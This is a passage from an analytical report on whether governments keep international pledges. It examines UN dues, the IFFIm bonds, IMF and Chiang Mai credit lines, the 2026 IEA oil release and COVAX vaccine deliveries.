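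An accounting rule made the shortage worse. At the end of a budget period, the UN had to return any unspent part of its budget to members, even money it had never received. Suppose members owe $100 million and pay $80 million, and the UN spends all $80 million. The other $20 million counts as unspent, so the UN takes $20 million off the members' next bills. It then starts the next period short of money even if everyone pays. Guterres called this a "Kafkaesque cycle" in his letter, quoted in Malay Mail's *Guterres warns UN faces ‘imminent financial collapse’* (2026).

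On 30 June 2026, the General Assembly changed the rule, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports. This stopped one drain on the UN's cash but brought in no new money. The next day, the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the UN had no cash beyond August. He hoped to keep the annual meeting of world leaders going in September by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026).

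The meeting went ahead. China had paid the UN $641.4 million at the start of September. The United States paid $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and $725 million for the regular budget on 15 September, a week before the meeting. The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN* reports that the $725 million payment removed the risk of the United States losing its vote in 2027. The United States still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget, and a US official had said that any payments would depend on further reform.

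The UN had meanwhile cut its regular budget for 2026 by $270 million, to $3.45 billion, and abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January (IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*). It also sent home a quarter of its uniformed peacekeepers, according to UA.News' *Pakistan urges UN not to weaken peacekeeping missions over budget cuts*, which relays a report in the newspaper Dawn. Governments had supplied these troops as promised, but the UN could not afford to keep them in the field.

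The commentary *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) points out that smaller budgets do not solve the problem of unpaid dues. If the UN cuts a budget of $100 million to $85 million, a member with a 22 per cent share owes $18.7 million instead of $22 million. If that member pays nothing, the UN still lacks 22 per cent of its reduced budget. Guterres's proposal for 2027 lowers the budget by another 1.2 per cent, but Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that such savings will not be enough to end the cash shortage.

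Peacekeeping is in a worse position than the regular budget. Unpaid peacekeeping dues rose from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion in the year to autumn 2026, and two countries owed about 88 per cent of them, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Article 19 of the UN Charter counts a member's arrears on all its assessed dues together, so a government that wants to keep its vote can choose which budget to pay.

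### Whether a legal duty makes governments pay

Governments pay their UN dues, which are a legal duty, more reliably than they meet the voluntary aid target, but the legal duty may not be the main reason, because the dues are much smaller. By the end of September 2026, 141 of the UN's 193 members had paid their regular dues for the year in full, whereas only four of the 34 main donors met the aid target. The American share of the UN's regular budget is about $760 million, less than 3 per cent of the $29 billion that the United States gave in aid in 2025, even after its cuts. A country like India gives up very little by paying the roughly $35 million it owes. Many governments would probably pay such sums without a treaty, because they value the UN or the reputation they gain by paying.

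The duty to pay also does little to make members pay on time. Only 55 members, or 28 per cent, paid within the 30 days that the UN allows. China pays in full but often late in the year, and its share is so large that the UN can run short of cash while it waits.

The United States offers a better comparison, since the same government cut its voluntary aid and withheld its dues in the same year. Nobody can bill it for the aid it did not give in 2025, but the unpaid dues remained a debt. It paid its 2025 dues to the regular budget in September 2026, more than a year and a half late. An analyst checking those dues would have found none of them paid in December 2025 and all of them paid ten months later.

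The threat of losing its vote probably influenced when the United States paid, because the payment came just before the Assembly met and was large enough to keep that vote under Article 19. One payment cannot prove this, and the UN had also made cuts that the administration wanted. Whatever the reason for the payment, the legal duty gave the UN a claim it could still collect and gave the United States something to bargain with.

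A penalty for non-payment also works only if the debtor can pay. Venezuela has lost its vote over arrears of about $38 million, and UN officials do not expect the money, partly because sanctions make payment difficult. The United States can pay but is too important to expel or ignore. It owed roughly 95 per cent of the total debt in January 2026, according to the UN official whom Massoud cites, so the penalty has been weakest against the member whose refusal does the most damage. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) concludes that only member states can improve payment discipline or settle the Article 19 question. The United States is one of the members that would have to agree, and it would have to ratify any change to the Charter.

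I would not expect a legal duty alone to protect an institution that needs money by a certain day.

 A debt that the UN collects in September 2026 could not pay for anything it needed to do in 2025.

### Money paid in before the crisis

The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) avoids this problem by collecting money before an emergency. Governments and private donors pay into it voluntarily, mostly year by year. When a disaster strikes, UN agencies apply for a grant, and the UN's humanitarian chief decides whether to approve it. The fund also sets money aside for older crises that donors have neglected, and can lend to agencies waiting for a donor's payment.

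Once a donor has paid into the fund, it cannot hold back its share because it dislikes a particular relief operation or faces the same disaster at home, but it can refuse to contribute again when the fund needs refilling. Franczak and Abrar put the fund's size at roughly $500 million to $600 million a year and identify its dependence on voluntary contributions as its main weakness. The General Assembly endorsed a target of $1 billion a year in 2016, which the fund has never reached. Even $600 million is less than 4 per cent of the $15.5 billion that the main donors gave in humanitarian aid in 2025, so the fund can start a relief operation but cannot pay for most of it.

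The fund's size is partly a result of its design. A donor that pays in advance gives up both control over where the money goes and the publicity of announcing help for a disaster in the news. Many governments are willing to do this with a small part of their aid budget and keep control of the rest. Franczak and Abrar suggest that donors could put in several years' money at once, which would protect the fund from a single bad year. But a government would have to find the whole sum now, when most aid budgets are shrinking.

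### Binding pledges that a fund can borrow against

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) has raised money since 2006 for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Britain, France, Italy, Norway and several other governments have signed legally binding agreements to pay the facility fixed sums each year, in some cases for twenty years or more. The facility sells bonds backed by these agreements, passes the proceeds to Gavi, and repays investors as the donors' instalments come in. This makes the money available at once while donors spread the cost over many years. The World Bank manages the facility's finances.

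Suppose a donor promises $10 million a year for twenty years, $200 million in all, and the facility can borrow at 4 per cent. The present value of the promise is

10 × (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $136 million

The facility could raise at most that much today, and the other $64 million would go to investors as interest. In practice it borrows less, to leave a margin of safety. Borrowing makes sense if a dollar spent on vaccine now does at least 47 per cent more good than a dollar spent on it gradually over the next twenty years. That is plausible for an infectious disease, because a child who is immune today also does not infect others later, but borrowing would be a bad bargain for something that is just as useful later.

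Franczak and Abrar report that the facility has raised more than $10 billion in this way, and stress that the model works only if the repayments are credible. No donor is known to have defaulted. These promises fall due every year, so they have a payment record, unlike callable capital, which no bank has ever called. The agreements contain one exception, under which donors pay slightly less if countries that receive the vaccines fall into long arrears with the International Monetary Fund.

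UN dues are also legally binding, so the law alone cannot explain the facility's better record. A government that withholds its UN dues disappoints other governments, which have reasons to stay on good terms with it. Refusing to pay the facility carries a higher penalty, because it would endanger payments to bondholders, and the government's own lenders would notice. Each instalment is also small compared with a national budget, and the government that signs the agreement cannot easily use later payments to bargain.

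The donors also selected themselves, by choosing to sign a strict agreement for a cause they already supported. The United States, which owes most of the UN's unpaid dues, is not among them. The donors' record is good evidence that willing governments can bind their successors to pay, but it gives little reason to expect a reluctant government to sign such an agreement.

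## Resources kept at home but owed on call: callable capital, credit lines and oil stocks

Under a callable obligation, a government keeps the resource in its own treasury, central bank or storage tanks but must supply it after a valid call. The institution therefore does not have to ask for a favour during a crisis, even though the government has not paid money into a fund in advance. How well this works depends largely on who votes on the call and how a government can still delay after the vote.

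### Callable capital and national budgets

IBRD, the World Bank's main lending arm, has about $13 of callable capital for every dollar its members have paid in, and has never called any of it. A call would apply equally to every share, and each government is liable only for its own part. Suppose the bank calls $10 billion and governments holding 30 per cent of the shares do not pay. The bank receives $7 billion. If the same governments refuse again, it must call about $4.3 billion more to raise the missing $3 billion, because only 70 per cent will arrive. The governments that pay therefore make up the shortfall, but none owes more than the callable capital it subscribed.

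Rating agencies count only part of a bank's callable capital when they judge how safe its bonds are. S&P, for example, gives credit mainly for capital promised by governments whose own ratings are at least as high as the rating it is meant to support. Many of the World Bank's shareholders also borrow from it, so if several large borrowers defaulted, the bank would be calling for capital from some of the governments that had just failed to repay it.

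Even a rich and willing government may be unable to pay quickly. In the World Bank's survey, only about 22 per cent of IBRD's callable capital was available without another vote in parliament, partly because of American law. Congress has approved the whole US subscription, including roughly $50 billion of callable capital, but has appropriated only about $7.7 billion of that, so the Treasury would need new legislation to pay the rest. If Congress delayed, the debt would remain valid, as it does when a member pays its UN dues late, but bondholders would have to wait for their money.

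### The IMF's New Arrangements to Borrow

The IMF has a similar promise and has called on it many times. Under the New Arrangements to Borrow, some forty governments and central banks keep credit lines open for the IMF to use when its members' ordinary subscriptions run short. The participants doubled these credit lines in 2021, to a total of roughly $500 billion.

The IMF's managing director proposes activating the credit lines. Participants that provide 85 per cent of the total must consent, and the IMF's executive board must approve. The IMF can then draw on the lines for up to six months. The United States provides slightly more than 15 per cent of the total, so it can block an activation alone.

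The IMF first used the arrangements in December 1998, for a loan to Brazil. It then activated them ten times in a row between April 2011 and February 2016, during and after the euro area's debt crisis, and stopped when an increase in members' permanent subscriptions took effect.

This is a good record, but lending to the IMF costs a government little. The lender earns interest, can still count the loan as part of its foreign reserves, and can ask for early repayment if its own finances come under strain. The 85 per cent rule also makes the record look better, because a call goes out only when almost all the lenders already support it.

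### Why nobody has used the Chiang Mai fund

During the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea had to accept harsh IMF conditions in return for loans. In 2000, in Chiang Mai, Thailand, the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed with China, Japan and South Korea to build a network of currency swaps. A country short of dollars would exchange its currency for a neighbour's dollars and reverse the exchange later. The countries merged these swaps into a single agreement in 2010 and doubled its size to $240 billion in 2014.

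Each central bank keeps its share until a member asks to borrow. The members approve a loan by a two-thirds majority, with votes weighted mainly by contribution, and aim to decide within about two weeks. China and Japan each have about 28 per cent of the votes, so neither can block a loan alone.

No member has ever drawn on the agreement in a crisis, probably because of its link to the IMF. A member without an IMF programme can borrow only part of its limit. That share was 20 per cent at first, rose to 30 per cent in 2014 and has been 40 per cent since 2021. Indonesia, whose limit is about $22.8 billion, could therefore borrow $9.1 billion without a programme. Lenders wanted the link so that the IMF would set and enforce the conditions and they would not have to do this to a neighbour, but borrowers had joined largely to avoid the IMF.

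When dollars became scarce in 2008, South Korea and Singapore each obtained a $30 billion swap line from the US Federal Reserve, with no IMF programme required. Indonesia arranged standby loans from Japan, Australia and the development banks. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve offered South Korea $60 billion, while the Chiang Mai agreement would have provided about $11.5 billion without an IMF programme. The delivery rate is undefined here, as it is for callable capital, but this case reflects worse on the commitment because members needed help and sought it elsewhere.

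### How the oil-stock system works

Governments have made much more use of their emergency oil. After Arab producers imposed an embargo in 1973, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which now has 32 members. Its 1974 treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (current version 2022), initially required each member to hold reserves equal to 60 days of net oil imports. The requirement rose to 90 days in November 1976, according to a collection of IEA decisions. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains that a government may own the oil itself, set up an agency to hold it or require oil companies to keep minimum stocks. Net exporters such as Canada and Norway have no duty to hold reserves.

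The treaty also contains an almost automatic call. If the group loses, or can expect to lose, at least 7 per cent of its normal oil consumption, the IEA's secretariat reports this to members. A committee must meet within 48 hours to check the figures, and has another 48 hours to report. The Governing Board, on which all the members sit, must then meet within 48 hours. Most institutions need a majority to approve action, but here the emergency measures go ahead unless a special majority of the Board votes within a further 48 hours to stop or change them. This takes at most eight days, after which members have 15 days to act.

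Every member must then cut its oil consumption, by 7 per cent at first and by 10 per cent once the loss reaches 12 per cent. Members cover the remaining shortfall from their reserves, in proportion to the amounts they must hold, and share the available oil.

Suppose two countries each use 10 million barrels of oil a day. The first imports all of its oil, and the second imports 5 million barrels and produces the rest. A war cuts the first country's imports by 2.6 million barrels a day, or 13 per cent of their joint consumption. Each country must reduce its consumption to 9 million barrels, making 18 million in total, but only 17.4 million are available, so they need 0.6 million a day from reserves. The first country draws 0.4 million and the second 0.2 million, because the first has to hold twice as much in reserve. The first now has 7.8 million barrels a day and the second has 10.2 million,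 so the second must supply the first with 1.2 million a day, although it lost none of its own supply.

Members have never used this sharing scheme, although Sweden asked for it in 1979. They have instead used a looser procedure, which can apply to smaller disruptions and which IEA (2005) traces to a Governing Board decision of July 1984. Governments can complete their consultations within 24 hours if necessary, according to IEA (2012). Each member should contribute roughly in proportion to its share of the group's oil consumption, but it supplies the oil "according to national circumstances". AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, explains that the Board also decides whether to release more and when to stop, and that the secretariat then advises members on how quickly to refill their stocks, usually over six months to a year.

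The treaty requires unanimity for emergency measures it does not provide for. The firm commitment is therefore to hold oil, while releases have depended on governments agreeing at the time.

### Six releases since 1974

| Date | Cause | Volume agreed |
|---|---|---:|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, including fuel savings |
| September 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
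| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | Closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels |

These are the volumes members agreed to make available, and buyers do not always take all of them. In 1991, the United States offered about 34 million barrels but sold only 17 million, because prices collapsed once the air war began. Members can also approve a release without opening their own stocks. In 2011, all 28 members approved a release, but the oil came from eight of the larger ones.

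In 2022, the United States counted about 60 million barrels from a much larger national release as its contribution to the second IEA action. The two actions together totalled 182.7 million barrels, a record until 2026 (The Indian Express, *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of emergency oil*, 2026).

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which then attacked shipping in the Gulf. By 11 March, exports through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen to less than 10 per cent of their earlier level (IEA, 2026). *Iran war sparks biggest ever release of global oil stockpiles* (Fernyhough, Leali and Munster, 2026) reports that IEA members met on a Tuesday and by the next day had agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels. Asian and Pacific members planned to supply oil immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from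 the end of March (IEA, 2026).

The country list in IEA (2026) adds up to 426 million barrels, which includes 28 million that Canada and Mexico promised from higher production. The United States pledged 172.2 million and Japan 79.8 million. Although the total was a large part of the members' reserves, it was small compared with what the world had lost. About 20 million barrels a day normally passed through the strait, so 400 million barrels would replace 20 days of traffic.

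Members were much slower to deliver the oil than to agree on its release. At the end of September, the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said members had released about two-thirds of the 400 million barrels (The Straits Times' *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks* (2026)). The US government complained that European countries had not delivered what they promised (Euronews' *US urges Europe to release more emergency oil reserves as prices surge* (2026)). President Trump, facing elections in November and record diesel prices, threatened to ban American diesel exports. On 2 October, the Group of Seven (G7) large economies announced a release of 100 million barrels over four months.

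*G7’s 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (Euronews, 2026) describes a document showing that the G7 meant the pledge to speed up and finish the March release, although it looked like a new promise. Adding the two announcements together would give 500 million barrels, but that total counts 100 million barrels twice.

On 7 October, the IEA said its members had released 325 million barrels so far, including extra oil from countries that had exceeded their pledges (Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026)). A week later the total was 330 million, with about 100 million still to come (Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026)). By early November, members had released 349 million and planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de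 pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer*.

The 349 million barrels are 87 per cent of the amount announced in March. This is not strictly a delivery rate, because members had set no common deadline. It also includes extra oil from some countries, which made up for others that were behind. Boursorama reports that Europe still had 33 million barrels to release, mainly from Germany and France. The two countries had pledged 34.1 million between them in March. Unless they have since promised more, most of their original pledge was apparently still in storage eight months later.

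Some of the oil that members count as released may not have reached anyone. The March plan included 119 million barrels of company stocks, which a government releases by lowering the minimum that companies must hold. A company can then sell the oil or keep it as ordinary stock. The National's *Opening the taps on diesel reserves is a risky gamble for Europe* (2026) points out that commercial stocks of oil products around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp rose in September, despite the shortage.

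### Whether the promise holds because the stock serves its owner

A common explanation for the oil system's success is that governments would want the stocks anyway. The IEA lets members use them in domestic emergencies. Governments also earn money by selling the oil they release, usually at a high price, and their own drivers benefit if the world price falls, whereas sending a battalion abroad brings no comparable return.

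The United States fits this explanation well. It is a net exporter with no duty to hold stocks, yet it has the largest known stockpile, according to KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil* (2026). It also wanted the 2026 release more than any other country did. An EU diplomat quoted in IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* said the pressure came mainly from Washington. Japan fits too. About 70 per cent of its oil imports pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Eastern Eye's *IEA orders record oil reserve release as Hormuz disruption rattles global markets*. Japan pledged four times as much oil as Germany, although it uses less than twice as much.

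But self-interest does not fully explain the size of the stocks. Australia imports most of its fuel, yet it fell below the 90-day requirement in 2012 and stayed there for more than a decade. Its government evidently thought a smaller reserve was enough, and the IEA could do little beyond publishing the shortfall each month.

Self-interest is also too weak to explain a large joint release. Suppose a country that uses 2 million barrels a day releases 10 million barrels over 100 days, lowering the world price by 20 cents a barrel. Its own consumers save $40 million, but if the other members together use twenty times as much oil, their consumers save $800 million. Because most of the savings go to other countries, governments need an agreement to release oil together, as with the shared emergency pool. Germany's economy minister referred to such an agreement when she justified her country's share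 by citing the IEA's principle of "mutual solidarity".

An owner that values its stock also has a reason to hold on to it. By autumn 2026, Europe had large reserves of diesel, the fuel in shortest supply, and a difficult winter ahead. Its stocks were well above the legal minimum, so the 90-day rule does not explain why governments held back. The American reserve is almost all crude oil and was at its lowest level since the early 1980s. Taking out much more could damage the salt caverns that hold it. In the delivery rule, C rises as a crisis goes on, because each barrel released makes the remaining ones more valuable to their owner.

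The American threat raised P, the penalty for refusing. Britain and the EU bought about 270,000 barrels of diesel a day from the United States, a third of their imports, so a ban would have hurt them badly. The G7 agreed to speed up the release while the United States was threatening the ban. Trump then said that a ban had never really been an option, and high prices might have persuaded Europe anyway. But the sequence suggests that pressure from one powerful member did more than the IEA's rules to get the last part of the oil released. The pressure also had limits, since later in October European officials doubted that it was the right time to release more than they had promised, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in El Balad's *مع تصاعد أزمات الشرق الأوسط.. وكالة الطاقة الدولية تلوح بالسحب من مخزونات*.

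The explanation therefore accounts for why most of the oil was in the tanks and why members could agree so quickly to use some of it. It gives much less reason to expect governments to share oil they think they may soon need themselves.

### Pandemic bonds and the wording of a trigger

An institution can avoid such arguments by agreeing in advance to release money as soon as published figures cross a set threshold. The World Bank tried this in 2017 with its pandemic bonds. Investors put up $320 million through the bonds and $105 million through similar contracts. They received high interest, paid largely by Japan and Germany, and would lose some or all of their money if one of several listed diseases spread far enough. The money would then go to poor countries fighting the outbreak. No government could refuse to pay, because the investors had already provided the cash.

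The bonds' weakness was their payout conditions. A coronavirus outbreak had to have lasted at least twelve weeks and killed at least 250 people, with at least 20 deaths in a second country. A statistical test also had to show that cases were still rising in poorer countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the outbreak did not meet all the bond conditions until 31 March. The World Bank confirmed this in mid-April and then allocated about $196 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. An outbreak that doubles every week grows roughly 4,000-fold in twelve weeks, so the bonds could pay only after the best time to contain it had passed.

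The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. It killed more than 2,200 people, but too few of them died in a second country to trigger a payment. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019, before COVID-19, that the scheme served investors better than it served countries at risk. The World Bank did not issue a second round of bonds.

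The strict conditions made the cover cheaper, because investors charge more when they are more likely to lose their money. On $425 million of cover, a trigger with a 5 per cent chance of a full payout each year costs donors at least $21 million a year, and one with a 20 per cent chance costs at least $85 million. Investors also want figures that nobody can easily manipulate. But the twelve-week wait delayed payment however fast the disease spread. A better design might have paid a small share when the WHO made its declaration and the rest as deaths rose.

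The IEA treaty handles false alarms differently. An early finding starts the emergency measures, and a special majority can stop them. This would suit a fast-moving crisis better than a long wait, and it could be adapted to money or computing power. But IEA members have never let their own system operate this way, so nobody knows whether governments would let it continue once they had to give something up.

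## Vaccine doses promised from private production

Companies, rather than governments, make most vaccines, just as they hold most of the world's computing power. An international body can contract with a company for future doses, but the government of the country where the doses are made can block their export. The Covid-19 pandemic has been the largest test of such contracts so far.

### What COVAX ordered and what arrived

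COVAX was a scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines for many countries at once. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, ran it with WHO, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Richer members paid for their own doses, and donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries.

COVAX ordered from several makers but relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. Associated Press' *Serum institute will deliver COVID-19 vaccines to COVAX, other nations by end-2021* (2021) reports that COVAX was counting on the company for nearly one billion doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. Deliveries began at the end of February 2021. A month later, India restricted exports as infections there surged. WHO and Gavi at first expected the interruption to affect about 90 million doses and to end by June, according to Associated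 Press (2021). Devex's *India crisis puts COVAX 150 million doses behind schedule* soon put the shortfall at 150 million.

The Serum Institute resumed exports on 26 November with a shipment to Tajikistan, its first for COVAX in seven months. By then it had supplied COVAX with just under 30 million doses, according to Al Jazeera's *India’s Serum Institute resumes vaccine exports to COVAX* (2021). That is about 3 per cent of the nearly one billion promised, some of which may not have been due in 2021.

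COVAX as a whole shipped its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it had delivered somewhat less than a billion by the end of 2021. The size of the shortfall depends on which target is used.

| Target for the end of 2021 | Doses | Share delivered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goal in spring 2021 | 2.3 billion | Under 44% |
| Goal before the September cut | 2 billion | Under 50% |
| Forecast in September 2021 | 1.425 billion | Under 71% |

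The first figure comes from Health Policy Watch's *Battling ‘supply constraints’, COVAX May Only Deliver 20% Of Vaccine Target* and the other two from BusinessWorld's *COVAX goal held back by India export restrictions*. When COVAX cut its forecast, it also moved the date for two billion doses to the first quarter of 2022 and said it was on target to meet it. The forecast counted doses available for delivery, which might not yet have been flown out.

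### Doses donated by the G7

Once its own orders fell behind, COVAX relied increasingly on doses from rich countries that had bought more than they needed. At their June 2021 summit in Cornwall, G7 leaders promised to share at least 870 million doses over the following year and aimed to deliver at least half by the end of 2021.

In October 2021, the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 261 million doses delivered out of 1.8 billion that rich countries had promised, or 14 per cent. The count includes donors outside the G7 and many doses not due until 2022, so 14 per cent is not a delivery rate. Still, most of the promised doses had not been delivered ten months after rich countries began vaccinating their own people. Governments mostly gave away doses once they no longer needed them, which is a weak form of the cost test.

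Donated doses were also harder to use than purchased ones. Some arrived at short notice or close to their expiry date, which made it hard for health ministries to plan vaccination campaigns around them. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025, donors should "endeavour" to give doses with enough shelf life, in large volumes and on a predictable schedule.

### Money, the queue and the border

COVAX failed to get doses on time for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

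COVAX's first problem was money. In 2020, rich governments ordered vaccines before anyone knew which would work, while COVAX still had to raise funds from donors before it could place firm orders for poorer countries. By June 2021, donors had pledged about $9.6 billion for those countries, but COVAX still cut its supply forecast three months later. Lack of money therefore explains COVAX's late start better than it explains the shortage in the second half of 2021.

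Starting late left COVAX further back in the queue. Suppose a plant makes 100 million doses a month, earlier customers have ordered 600 million, and COVAX then orders 200 million. If the company fills orders in sequence, COVAX gets nothing for six months, even though it has a valid contract and has paid. If the company divides each month's output in proportion to the orders, COVAX gets 25 million doses a month and has 150 million after six months. A buyer whose contract fixes the number of doses but not its place in the queue can therefore receive very little when doses matter most. COVAX complained of "the prioritisation of bilateral deals by manufacturers and countries" in a statement quoted by AFP (2021).

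Not all of the shortfall came from broken promises. Gavi's September forecast, *COVAX*, also cites difficulties in expanding production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Regulators had not yet approved some of the other vaccines.

The export halt was a separate failure. By late November 2021 the Serum Institute had produced more than 1.25 billion doses, above its target of one billion for the year, but COVAX had received about 2.4 per cent of them. A larger budget or a more productive factory would not have solved the problem, because the company already had the doses that COVAX had contracted for.

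By mid-April 2021 India had exported more than 66 million doses through COVAX, sales and gifts, according to Innovations in Healthcare (2021). Many of the doses it then kept went to poor people in India, which was itself eligible for COVAX's help, so the halt was not simply hoarding. But it did divert vaccine from poor countries without a factory to one that had a factory. Exports resumed when Indian infections were at their lowest in months and the Serum Institute had passed its target, so C in the delivery rule had fallen.

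### Influenza vaccine promised in exchange for virus samples

WHO already had a way of reserving vaccine before a pandemic, but only for influenza. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Under the framework, countries send virus samples to a WHO network of laboratories, and a company that wants those samples must sign a contract with WHO and promise something in return.

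Under the model contract, WHO's *SMTA 2*, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list. One is to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO in "real time", meaning as the doses leave the production line. Others include reserving doses for WHO at affordable prices and licensing the technology to makers in developing countries. With real-time delivery, WHO does not have to wait behind customers who ordered first, so in the earlier example it would get 10 million doses in the first month.

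WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 contracts with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with large makers of diagnostic tests and 76 with universities and other research bodies. The research bodies do not have to offer anything, but 29 have volunteered to, mostly training. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts. The totals may differ because the first list leaves out contracts that newer ones have replaced.

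Together the contracts secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, as well as up to five million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. If makers produced four billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO would receive 440 million, enough for 220 million people at two doses each. That would help protect health workers and others at high risk, but most people in poorer countries would have to wait for other supplies.

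No influenza pandemic has occurred since the framework began, so nobody has called on the promised vaccine. Its delivery rate is therefore undefined, as it is for callable capital. WHO and the manufacturers review each contract at least every four years, which keeps the contracts up to date but cannot show whether the vaccine would be delivered in a pandemic.

Other buyers have also reserved output from the same companies. Fierce Pharma's *With an eye on future pandemics* reports that GSK has contracts for pandemic influenza vaccine with WHO, the United States and Canada, and has agreed to reserve 85 million doses for 12 European countries. A company can honour WHO's 10 per cent and sell the rest to governments, unless it has promised those governments fixed amounts so early that supplying them would take its whole output. It would then have to break one of its contracts, and the customer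 whose government controls the plant would be in the strongest position.

### The share in the Pandemic Agreement

After Covid-19, WHO's members set out to extend this exchange to other diseases. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12 (WHO 2025), "participating" manufacturers would sign binding contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices.

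A plant making 50 million doses a month would therefore donate at least 5 million and offer up to another 5 million for sale. The donation is the firmer commitment, because 20 per cent is only a target and the text allows "flexibility" over the part that WHO would buy. The agreement also leaves open which companies count as participating. If the makers of the best vaccine did not take part, WHO could receive 20 per cent of everyone else's output and still have no claim on that vaccine.

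These terms are not yet in force. Members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), which will cover how countries share pathogens and what they get back. No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications.

The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. Their ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no annex, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. They plan three more rounds between January and March 2027 and hope to finish by May. In late 2026, the 20 per cent share was still an agreement to agree later, much like Article 43 of the UN Charter in 1945.

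### What the makers and the poorer states want

Vaccine makers want fast access to pathogen data with few conditions. David Reddy, who heads their international federation, IFPMA, points out that Chinese scientists posted the genome of the Covid-19 virus in a public database in January 2020, which let companies start work at once. "It worked incredibly well," he told NPR in a report carried by KBIA, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). IFPMA's *Pandemic preparedness* cites a joint declaration in which makers also pledged to reserve part of their real-time production for people at high risk in lower-income countries. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no percentage that a government could enforce.

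Companies that sign contracts would also benefit from knowing their full obligations in advance. A European Union proposal published by the EEAS would bar governments from making further benefit-sharing demands for products that a contract already covers.

Poorer states want companies to accept binding terms before receiving pathogen data. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states in September 2026, argued that countries should not have to rely on "ad hoc negotiations" during a pandemic. African states propose that regional centres keep control of the data and release it only to manufacturers that have signed contracts. The European Union opposes making standard contracts a condition of access, although Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that the EU's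 own model also includes binding contracts. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when a company must sign and how much of the contract the annex should fix.

After what happened to COVAX, the poorer states have good reason not to rely on goodwill, but their leverage is doubtful. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that a company refused a sample by one source can often get the pathogen from another, and that proving which sample or sequence it used may be impractical. The United States, which has left WHO, is already negotiating with individual countries to exchange health aid for pathogen data. Love proposes attaching the obligation instead to the authorisation and sale of the finished product, where governments have power over the maker.

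Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a group that supports the developing countries' position, objects that a company could refuse to sign once it had the data. Her objection is strong if only poorer countries require a contract, because a company that earns most of its money in Europe and America could afford to delay selling elsewhere, but it is much weaker if European regulators impose the same condition. Love's plan would probably be the more effective of the two, but it needs cooperation from the rich governments that have been most reluctant to impose conditions.

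### When the host government forbids delivery

A company cannot lawfully ship doses it has promised by contract if the government of the country where its plant is located forbids their export. Many supply contracts also excuse a supplier whose own government prevents it from delivering. Even if WHO won compensation in court, the money would not provide vaccine when it was needed.

Other countries besides India have done this. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Australian government had the vaccine maker CSL fill domestic orders before it exported to the United States. In March 2021, Italy used European Union rules to block about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. Governments that normally honour contracts and support open trade can still put their own citizens first, even when the buyers are rich allies.

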